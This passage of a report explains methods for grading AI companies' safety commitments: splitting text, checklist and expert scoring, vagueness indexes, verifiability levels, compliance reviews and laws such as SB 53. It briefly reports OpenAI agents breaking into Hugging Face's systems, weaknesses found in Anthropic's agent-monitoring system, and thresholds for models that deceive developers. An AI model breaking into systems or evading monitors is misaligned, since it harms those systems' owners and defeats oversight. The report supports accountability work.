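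Zhu's rule for lists depends on the word that introduces them. After "including", every item named is part of the promise, although the list may not be complete. After "for example", "such as" or "e.g.", the items are only illustrations. A company that promises to test for severe risks "including cyberattacks" must test for cyberattacks, while one that promises to test for severe risks "such as cyberattacks" could test for something else. The rule is consistent with a convention lawyers use to interpret statutes. But people who write company policies may not choose these words that carefully, so graders will sometimes read more into them than the company intended.

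The 2x threshold is an awkward case here too. The figure comes after "e.g.", so on a strict reading it is an illustration that the company could remove without changing the commitment. Google DeepMind later removed it, and Zhu counted this as a weakening because the threshold no longer had a number attached. This is surely the better reading, since "substantially accelerating" means very little without a number, whereas "severe risks" still means something without the example of cyberattacks.

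A reasonable rule is to start a new commitment whenever the company promises a different action, and to treat a list of things under a single action as the scope of one commitment. Under this rule, "we will test for cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage" is one commitment. The White House sentence about trust and safety teams contains five, because it also mentions advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and working to manage the risks of AI. Wang and colleagues turned that sentence into four of their 30 questions, with none for the last item.

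Important qualifications can be in a neighbouring sentence. Anthropic's promise not to use a new model for 14 days appears to apply to every future model that advances the frontier, but the sentence before it contains the words "as an experiment". The effect of the promise depends heavily on how long the experiment lasts. Häggström, a critic who finds the wait hopelessly inadequate, calculates that it would add up to 84 days if it applied to six generations of models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress that Lifland expects. Both had to assume a duration because Anthropic had not promised one. A grader should store the promise and the sentence before it together as one commitment.

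Promises can also appear in more than one document. The Seoul text repeats most of the White House list, so a grader who counted every sentence would give companies that signed both double credit for much the same promises. Recording both versions, linking them and counting only the more specific one avoids this. The Seoul version leaves out the trust and safety teams, so the White House clause about them is counted separately.

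Companies also move promises between documents. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it removed detailed plans for security audits. Zhu found that a looser version of those plans survived in the Frontier Compliance Framework. Someone who collected only the main policy would have recorded the promise as removed.

### How splitting changes an average

The same text can get different average scores depending on how graders divide it into commitments. Suppose a company has made four commitments, and a grader gives 1 to the only specific one and 0 to the other three, for an average of 25 percent. A second grader splits the specific commitment into three (the company will publish a report, the report will cover cyberattacks, and it will appear by June). Each part scores 1, so the average is three out of six, or 50 percent. A third grader leaves that commitment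 whole but splits one of the vague ones into three, so the average is one out of six, or 17 percent.

In general, if *n* commitments have an average score of *m*, and a grader splits one that scores *s* into *k* parts that each score the same, the new average is:

(*nm* + (*k* − 1)*s*) / (*n* + *k* − 1)

In a longer document, a single split matters much less. If ten of 40 commitments are specific, splitting one of those ten into three raises the average only from 25 to 29 percent. But if the grader splits all ten in the same way, the average rises to 30 out of 60, or 50 percent. This consistent error is the more serious concern. Detailed promises have more parts and are easier to split, so a grader who divides texts too finely will tend to overstate how specific they are.

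Zhu measured how much the unit of counting affects the silent revision rate, which is the share of material changes that a company's own account of a revision does not identify. When Zhu counted each commitment separately, 64 percent of the 392 changes were silent. The rate fell to 49 percent when Zhu grouped the changes by document section and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. It was 58 percent when a section counted as silent only if more than half of its changes were silent.

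Graders should therefore finish dividing the text before they score any of it, and publish the resulting list of commitments. Ideally, two people would divide the same document separately and compare the results. In Zhu's main reliability checks, language models repeated the coding three times, and the results agreed closely on which changes were material. But each run started from the same list of commitments, so the checks did not test how consistently the text could be divided.

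## Scoring how specific the wording is

Once a grader has a fixed list of commitments, there are three practical ways to score the wording. A grader can check whether each commitment has the parts a precise promise needs. An expert can read a whole policy and judge how fully it deals with each topic. Or a language model can label thousands of passages as specific or vague. These methods differ greatly in cost, and the same text can score well under one and badly under another.

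### A seven-point checklist

The checklist below is an illustration that combines rules from published rubrics, and no organisation uses it in this form. The points for actor, scope and threshold and the ranking of verbs come from Zhu's codebook for deciding whether a revision had changed a commitment. The point for a date follows Climate Action 100+, which counts a climate target only if it gives a year.

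| Part | Points | What earns them | Wording that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 1 | The company, or a named person or body within it | "appropriate governance function" |
| Action | 1 | An act that a reader could recognise as done or not done | "empowering" teams |
| Scope | 1 | The models, risks or activities that the promise covers | "emerging risks" |
| Threshold | 1 | A number or test result that two people would read the same way | "meaningful uplift" |
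| Date | 1 | A deadline, a fixed interval or a fixed period | "regularly review" |
| Obligation strength | 0 to 2 | 2 for "will", "must" or "commit"; 1 for "aim" or "intend"; 0 for "may", "consider" or "recommend" | "may consider", "as appropriate" |

The wordings in the last column come from real commitments, most of which Stelling and colleagues quote.

When a commitment mixes strong and weak words, its obligation score depends on the weakest. The Emirati company G42 promised to seek outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". This scores 0 regardless of the verb, because G42 can always decide that advice is not appropriate. "We will consider" also scores 0, because a company can keep that promise without taking any action.

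When tracking revisions, Zhu rejected the quicker method of scoring only the verbs because it would have missed changes of scope, actor and consequence, which made up most of the material changes in the frameworks.

The five commitments from the previous section score as follows:

| Commitment | Actor | Action | Scope | Threshold | Date | Obligation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute promise (OpenAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
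| Framework promise (Seoul) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Trust and safety clause (White House) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2x threshold (Google DeepMind) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

OpenAI's promise of computing power for superalignment research gets full marks. It stated how much computing power OpenAI would give, what it was for and over what period (four years), and "dedicating" is as strong as "will". A commitment with all these parts can still be ambiguous. This one doesn't specify whether the researchers would get an equal share each year or most of it at the end.

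The framework promise loses only the threshold point, arguably unfairly, since a company either publishes a document or doesn't. But its scope point is generous, because the signatories promised a framework on "severe risks" without defining "severe". A stricter scorer would withhold that point and give the promise 5.

The 14 in the 14-day wait counts towards the date and not the threshold, to avoid scoring the same number twice. The phrase about models that advance "the frontier of capabilities" needs a threshold but has no number attached. The words "as an experiment" don't lower the score, because the checklist has no point for how long a promise lasts.

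A scorer has to consider the 2x threshold together with the measures that depend on it. Google DeepMind's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, lists stronger security for models that reach the threshold as "recommended". Recommendations rank lowest on Zhu's scale, and this one does not name anyone who must act on it. The threshold therefore gets 0 for both obligation and actor.

The trust and safety clause scores 3 even though it promises almost nothing. It gets one point for naming the signatories and two for the word "commit", although a strict scorer might take one off for "generally". The 2x threshold also scores 3, despite containing a specific number. Any promise that a company makes in its own name with a firm verb gets at least 3 points. Graders should publish the six separate marks along with the total so that readers can tell these two commitments apart.

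### Graded expert judgement

Scoring commitments one at a time with a checklist can't capture what a company leaves out. A framework could score 7 on every promise it contains without promising anything about halting development. Stelling and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a list of what a framework ought to contain. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

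They took the list from a proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It has 65 weighted criteria in four areas, and each area counts for a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, which includes looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that it has reached that level;
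- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards and the evidence that they work;
- risk governance, meaning who decides, who can object and who checks.

Each criterion has its own short checklist. One criterion is whether the company has clearly set out the maximum risk it will accept in each area of danger. The company can meet it in words, for example by describing a scenario. A separate criterion covers whether the company gives numbers.

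Stelling and colleagues scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A criterion gets 0 if the company's framework never mentions it, 10 for a bare mention, 25 for limited information, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, 75 for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90 for comprehensive detail, and 100 for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because they think distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers.

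"We may consider" earns lower marks than "we will", since one purpose of a framework is to settle in advance what the company will do, so that others can examine it. On some criteria, a company can make up for weaker wording by letting outside auditors check its practices.

One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed every mark for consistency. For each of the 780 marks (12 companies on 65 criteria), Stelling and colleagues published a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. This is probably the study's most useful feature, because a reader who disagrees with a mark can see exactly where the disagreement lies.

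| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
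| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

Anthropic's marks are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the version it published in February 2026. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is a reason to read G42's marks with some care.

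The last row is for an imaginary company that copied its competitors' best-scoring provision on each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap suggests that much of the industry's vagueness is a choice, since some company has already published something better. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered leaders in AI capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that the leaders could learn from the others, but also that smaller developers may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

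The industry's best ideas combined would score only 54 percent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and scores are low partly because the field is new.

### Words that companies leave undefined

Stelling and colleagues found that companies rarely define the key words in their promises. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. They typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions for deciding whether a risk qualified. Google DeepMind, for example, tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". It scored 10 percent on the criterion that requires a description in words.

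A few companies were more specific. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it set no limit for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither OpenAI nor any other company said what probability of such harm it would accept. Under OpenAI's definition, a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance of thousands of deaths are both risks of "severe harm", but they would require very different safeguards.

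Thresholds for dangerous abilities have the same weakness. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on giving numbers, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (a real increase in someone's ability to cause harm). OpenAI gave one of the clearest numerical thresholds, for AI that improves itself. It applies when an improvement as large as the one between the OpenAI models o1 and o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". That is much more precise than "substantially accelerating", although "several" could mean three months or eight.

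Companies were even vaguer about safeguards. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". No company set a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

### What a percentage mixes together

SaferAI's marks reflect both how precisely a company writes and how many subjects it covers, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean vague wording. Amazon scored 74 percent for its measures against theft of its models, the highest mark of the twelve companies, after devoting nearly three pages to them and naming particular encryption standards. Its total was only 18 percent because it offered little on many other criteria. Naver came second to last overall but scored 90 percent on how often it tests its models, which it promised to do every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold.

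Experts can also score hedged wording more generously than a checklist does. On halting development, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues called this heavily hedged but gave it 50 percent, the same as the firmer commitments from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On the seven-point checklist, "may" gets 0 for obligation, and "material and unjustifiable" earns no threshold point. The checklist better shows how firmly xAI has bound itself, though the experts may have been right to give the company some credit for mentioning a shutdown at all.

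SaferAI's marks also depend on which documents the graders read and how heavily they penalise discretion, which helps explain why its ranking differs from those of other indexes.

Stelling and colleagues contrast their criteria with broader ones, including those in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024). That rubric has seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators, and a grader gives each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Alaga and colleagues proposed using it in a survey of experts, an audit, or a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see one another's reasoning and then grade again. They did not grade any company.

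An expert who gives a letter grade for a quality such as "robustness" has to decide what a robust framework would contain. Stelling and colleagues' criteria cover particular practices, so a company can see what to add. But a company could satisfy many of them with a well-documented but poorly designed process, which an expert grading for robustness ought to notice. The narrower criteria are still better for scoring wording, because two graders are more likely to be judging the same thing.

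### Sorting text automatically

Reading frameworks this closely is slow, and climate researchers have far more text to analyse. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used ClimateBERT, a language model for climate text, to calculate a Cheap Talk Index for each of 14,584 annual reports that about 1,500 large companies had published for 2010 to 2020.

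The researchers built ClimateBERT from DistilRoBERTa, a small model already trained on general text. They trained it further on about two million paragraphs from climate news, scientific abstracts and company reports, then on paragraphs labelled by hand so that it could apply the same labels to new ones. *ClimateBert* (2021) reports that the climate training helped modestly, cutting the error rate by about 7 percent in a related task, deciding whether a paragraph presented climate change as a risk, an opportunity or neither.

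To score a report, the model picks out the paragraphs about climate, marks which of those contain a commitment or an action, and labels each of these as specific or not. The index is then a simple fraction:

CTI = (commitments that are not specific) / (all commitments)

Suppose a report has 40 paragraphs about climate. The model finds a commitment or action in 25 of them and labels 10 of the 25 as specific. The other 15 are vague, so the index is 15 / 25 = 0.60. The 15 climate paragraphs without a commitment or action don't affect the result. If the company adds five vague commitments the following year, the index rises to 20 / 30 = 0.67. If it instead deletes ten of the original vague commitments, the index falls to 5 / 15 = 0.33, even though the company has promised nothing new. A low index therefore means that a small share of a company's commitments is vague, and the company may still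 have promised little.

A grader could calculate the same fraction from checklist scores by choosing a cut-off. If a commitment needs at least 4 points out of 7 to count as specific, two of the five AI examples fall short and the index is 0.40. If it needs all 7, four fall short and the index is 0.80. The index's yes-or-no labels also depend on a cut-off, but they don't show what it is.

By this measure, corporate climate reporting grew much vaguer. In a summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues reported that climate commitments increased by nearly 20 percent between 2010 and 2020, while cheap talk increased by almost 80 percent. Companies targeted by the investor group Climate Action 100+ had an index about 4 to 6 percentage points lower than similar companies, but companies that had only endorsed climate disclosure guidelines had a slightly higher one. The researchers also examined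 whether companies with a high index later cut their emissions less.

### Problems with the specific label

The index sorts text by machine, which depends on the labels people gave the training examples, and those labels are a serious weakness. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 61 studies, reports that the people who labelled paragraphs for specificity agreed only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained model scored 77 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, close to the scores of much simpler methods. Models of this kind scored above 80 percent on other tasks, such as spotting commitments.

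The labellers may have disagreed partly because "specific" is hard to define. Calamai and colleagues give the definition as clear, tangible details particular to the company, which can include explanations as well as goals. In their summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues describe specific commitments as "numerical and quantifiable". *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026), which uses the same dataset to test a newer model, mentions "concrete commitments or measurable targets". A promise to close the company's last coal plant would meet the first definition but not the second, because it contains no number. Splitting specificity into separate questions about actor, action, scope, threshold and date avoids some of this ambiguity, because a scorer only has to decide whether each part is present.

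The label for commitments is also wider than the definition that AI graders use. It covers a company's past actions as well as its future targets, so a detailed account of last year's achievements lowers the index. Models also still confuse talk about climate action with promises to act. *ESGPT* (2026) describes a test in which five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, read a passage where a company quoted a United Nations report on what the world must do to limit warming. All five marked the passage as about the company's own commitments and actions. Stronger models now exist, but a grader should still check a sample by hand, particularly because safety frameworks contain long discussions of risk that sound like promises.

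ClimateBERT would not transfer directly to AI frameworks. The *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-specificity* states that the model was trained on paragraphs and may not work well on sentences. A paragraph from a framework may contain one precise promise and four vague ones, and the model would give all five a single label. Someone could retrain it, however. One developer has trained it further on 2,000 hand-labelled paragraphs from the sustainability reports of Fortune Global 500 companies and published that version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

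Automatic sorting would hardly be worth the effort for frameworks alone. The documents that Stelling and colleagues reviewed came to just over 100 pages, which a few people can score by hand. It makes more sense for the thousands of blog posts, interviews and announcements in which AI companies also make promises, where it could find passages for a person to score.

### Lists of vague words

Researchers who study website privacy policies have tried the simpler approach of looking for particular words. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) seeks to explain how vague terms make people more wary of sharing their data. In *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers developed a way to compare how vague whole policies are. They used it to test whether disclosures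 that governments require are clearer than those that companies write as they please, and suggested that regulators could use the scores to find the worst policies. *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reused a list of 40 vague terms, which experts had compiled by reading 15 policies, to study how a model represents vagueness.

The vague terms fall into four categories, and AI commitments contain examples of all of them:

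- conditions with an unclear trigger, such as "as appropriate";
- generalisations, such as "generally" in the White House clause on trust and safety teams;
- words for possibility, such as "may";
- loose quantities, such as the "several months" in OpenAI's threshold.

These categories usefully supplement the checklist, which mainly covers what a commitment contains. After awarding points, a scorer can reread the commitment for words of these four kinds and ask whether any of them cancels a point. In the White House clause, for instance, a scorer would then notice "generally", which is easy to miss when looking only at the verb "commit".

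Counting vague words is too crude to use by itself. A vague term may become precise if the company defines it in the next paragraph, and "may" is harmless in a sentence about what attackers may do. *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies* (Lebanoff and Liu, 2018) introduced the first collection of policies in which people had marked both vague words and vague sentences, to help models take account of context. Even a perfect detector of vague words would miss what a company leaves out. For example, "We will test our models" contains none of the listed terms but doesn't say what the tests are for, when they will happen or what result would matter.

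### Vague wording and honest uncertainty

Companies can reasonably defend vague wording, because nobody knows exactly which test results would show that a model is dangerous, and a company that commits to a number too early may be bound by the wrong one. Cohere left some risks out of its framework, saying that research into them was "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google DeepMind described its thresholds for models that might deceive their developers as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Such statements score badly on specificity, but they are arguably more honest than an invented figure.

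Stelling and colleagues' results give this defence some support. A company that combined the industry's best practices would score only 39 percent on risk analysis, which includes risk limits and thresholds, and this suggests that good methods may not exist yet. The same company would score 75 percent on governance, where it can borrow methods from banks and nuclear operators. But the median company scored only 20 percent on governance, and eight of the twelve scored 0 for having an executive responsible for risk. Naming the person who can stop a release requires no new science, so scientific uncertainty can't excuse being vague about it.

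A company can also be precise about what it will do when it is uncertain about the facts. Naver doesn't know what its tests will find, but it could say how often it would run them. A company that has no good test for a danger could promise to publish one by 1 June 2027 and, until then, to treat every new model as though it had crossed the threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the AI companies' industry body, frameworks prepare developers for safety problems by specifying thresholds, tests and safeguards before a model exists.

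A commitment can be specific even when it leaves the company discretion. For example, xAI could replace its statement about shutting down a system with "If one of our systems contributes to a death, we will shut it down within 24 hours, and our head of safety may restart it only after publishing the reasons." Although the company still decides whether to restart the system, this version would score 7 because readers know who decides, when, and what they will be told.

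According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A company can write an exception for that case, as OpenAI has done, but even a precisely worded exception weakens the promise. A precise threshold may also turn out to be wrong, and the company will then have to choose between following a bad rule and revising it in public. That is a drawback, but if the company revises the rule, the public can at least see what changed, which is much harder when a company replaces one vague phrase with another.

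Graders should give an honestly vague promise the same wording score as an evasive one, since they can't reliably infer a company's motives from its text. If the company says that a threshold is provisional, graders can record that next to the score, along with any date by which the company has promised to replace the threshold.

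## Scoring whether outsiders can check a commitment

OpenAI's promise of computing power for superalignment research got full marks for its wording, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. They would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it the researchers used, and OpenAI published neither figure. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the same weakness. If researchers there began using a new model on the third day, customers would see no difference in the model when it came out.

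Both promises concern what happens inside the company, where outsiders can't look. The scale below rates verifiability on four levels. Like the wording checklist, it is an illustration rather than a published standard.

| Level | What an outsider has to go on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A promise to delete old model weights, with no report afterwards |
| 1 | The company's word | Anthropic's announcement that it had met its jailbreak goal |
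| 2 | A public document or product that settles the matter for anyone who looks | A safety framework on a company's website by a set date |
| 3 | Confirmation from an independent party with access to the company's staff, systems or records | A reviewer who has read the logs showing when staff first used a model |

Graders will probably disagree most about the line between levels 1 and 2. A public model card earns a 2 for a promise to publish a model card, but a 1 for a promise to run a certain test, because the card is only the company's own account of having run it. The splitting rule divides "we will test every model for cyberattack skills and publish the results" into two commitments because it contains two actions, with a 1 for the testing and a 2 for the publishing.

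Level 3 isn't always better than level 2. If a company promises to publish something, anyone can see whether it has, and an auditor would add nothing. Graders can treat a 2 as full marks for such promises.

The score should reflect only evidence that the company has provided, or promised to provide, as of the day of scoring. Otherwise almost every commitment would get a 3, since a company could in principle let an auditor look at anything.

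### The five commitments

| Commitment | Wording (out of 7) | Verifiability (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute promise (OpenAI) | 7 | 0 |
| Framework promise (Seoul) | 6 | 2 |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | 6 | 0 |
| Trust and safety clause (White House) | 3 | 0 |
| 2x threshold (Google DeepMind) | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI's compute promise is the best-worded of the five commitments and the trust and safety clause is one of the vaguest, but they share the lowest verifiability score. The compute promise describes a definite fact that outsiders can't see. No fact would settle whether a company had kept the trust and safety clause. Even if the company published the size and budget of its trust and safety team, readers would still not know whether the team was "empowered".

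The promise to publish a framework gets a 2 because anyone could look for the document on the day of the summit in France. That score covers only publication. Each promise inside a framework needs its own score, and many of those will be lower.

Outsiders can track how fast released models improve, but they have to take Google DeepMind's word for how much its models speed up its own research. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, so outsiders should at least get the company's account regularly, and a score of 1 seems fair. Google DeepMind had no such duty when it published the 2x wording in February 2025.

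The 14-day wait gets a 0 because the promise covers only the wait itself, not any way for outsiders to check it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, independent people who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. If Anthropic lets them see when its research teams first used each new model, and they report what they find, the score would rise from 0 to 3 with no change to the promise's wording.

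### Raising the score

The easiest improvement is to promise a dated public report. If OpenAI had promised to state every January what share of the compute it had used on superalignment so far, the promise would have scored 1. A company can still lie in such a report, but publishing a false figure is riskier than saying nothing, because employees who know the real figure will read it.

A commitment is also easier to check if the company names the evidence in advance. Anthropic could say that it will log when it finishes training each model and when researchers first use it. It could then publish a hash of the log, as Zhu does with policy documents. The hash wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but an auditor who later saw the log could tell whether anyone had altered it. This would be most useful for promises that cover short periods, since an auditor who arrives six months later can't observe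 a 14-day wait.

Outside evaluators can raise the score for promises about what a model does, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. They have mostly tested models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that this reveals little about a developer's internal safeguards. Companies also hedge their promises to use evaluators. Anthropic's policy provides for tests by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for outside evaluation "when available and feasible".

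Whistleblowers can reveal that a company has broken a promise, but they rarely confirm that it has kept one, so a channel for them shouldn't raise a score by itself. The channel does make the company's word somewhat more believable, because more people could contradict it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

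These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who allocates compute between research teams would probably not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

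### Third-party compliance reviews

The most direct route to level 3 is a third-party compliance review, where an independent party assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to contain the risk. A company could pass a compliance review with a framework that hardly protects anyone. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

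Homewood and colleagues set out three versions that a company might adopt:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | The same, with a firm that tests AI models | The same, with experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts and public documents | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations, code and monitoring systems |
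| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has not complied | Nothing has to wait | Some work waits until it complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would not raise any of the five commitments to level 3. An organisation chart doesn't show when a team first used a model, and the public would learn only that a reviewer had visited. A company that says "independent experts have reviewed our compliance" may have commissioned any of the three versions, so a grader should find out what the reviewer saw and what they were free to publish.

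Reviews may also make companies keep more of their promises. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields that found employees performed better when they expected an audit, and they note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. A credible review would also give competitors better information about how careful a company is, which matters because some companies judge acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released.

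Vague wording limits what a reviewer can check. Homewood and colleagues describe one method in which the reviewer translates the framework into a list of controls and checks each one. This works for Naver's promise to test its models every three months but works badly for Meta's promise to reduce risk to "moderate levels", because the reviewer would have to invent a definition of "moderate" or accept Meta's.

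The idea of inspecting companies from the inside gained support in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

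Charnock and colleagues describe both visits as valuable but limited. At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Both visits would count as level 3, but only for the narrow parts of the two companies' frameworks that the investigators examined.

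For later assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive details, but the evaluators would control the rest of the text and would say if a redaction affected their conclusions. That last condition seems especially important, because if a company could remove unfavourable findings, readers of level 3 evidence would again be relying on the company's own word.

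### The case for secrecy

Companies have a good reason not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would also help someone trying to steal them. This partly explains why companies received low marks for weight security.

Giving a reviewer access also carries risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they write, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access the banking data of Capital One, an Amazon customer.

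The usual reply is that an auditor can confirm what the public can't safely see. Banks and cloud providers already work this way. A company can vet reviewers, record which files they open and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site evaluators are easier to secure than remote ones, although they are also more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their task. Some AI companies have accepted outside checks on security itself. OpenAI commits in its framework to third-party audits of its security controls, and Anthropic has outside certification for ISO 27001, an information security standard.

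The reply is largely convincing. Secrecy is a reason to keep a commitment off level 2, but not to leave it at 0 or 1. Secrecy also matters little for promises that aren't about security. A thief would learn almost nothing from the percentage of compute that OpenAI spent on superalignment. If the total was commercially sensitive, an accountant could have checked it and published only the percentage.

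Reviews also take up managers' time, the fees may be too high for small developers, and staff may be guarded in front of a reviewer. A careless review that clears a company could be worse than none, because people would trust it. Even internal checks were scarce in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0 on the internal audit criterion.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

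SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made companies' safety frameworks enforceable. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of the statute's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of AI inside the company. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state attorney general can pursue.

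The company still decides what to promise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims.

Those means are mostly documents that the companies write. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. This is all still level 1 evidence, though a company can now be fined for materially false statements. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the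 full text for five years, which preserves some evidence for later.

An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed in July 2025, would have required auditors to check companies against their own safety protocols from 2030. The enacted law has no such requirement, and legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on frameworks. Of the three states' laws, this looks like the most promising route to level 3, though much will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

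The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. A company can show that it meets them by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that satisfies set criteria, so they have less freedom than in California to choose its contents. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, that is far more than California's penalty.

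Most of the five commitments fall outside these rules because they appear in blog posts, essays and agreements with governments. SB 53 might cover some of them indirectly, because it prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A false announcement by Anthropic that it had waited 14 days could conceivably count. A threshold like Google DeepMind's belongs in the framework, so it is enforceable in principle. But the company only "recommended" the security measures attached to it, so it's hard to see how failing to adopt them would be a violation.

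### Accusations against OpenAI

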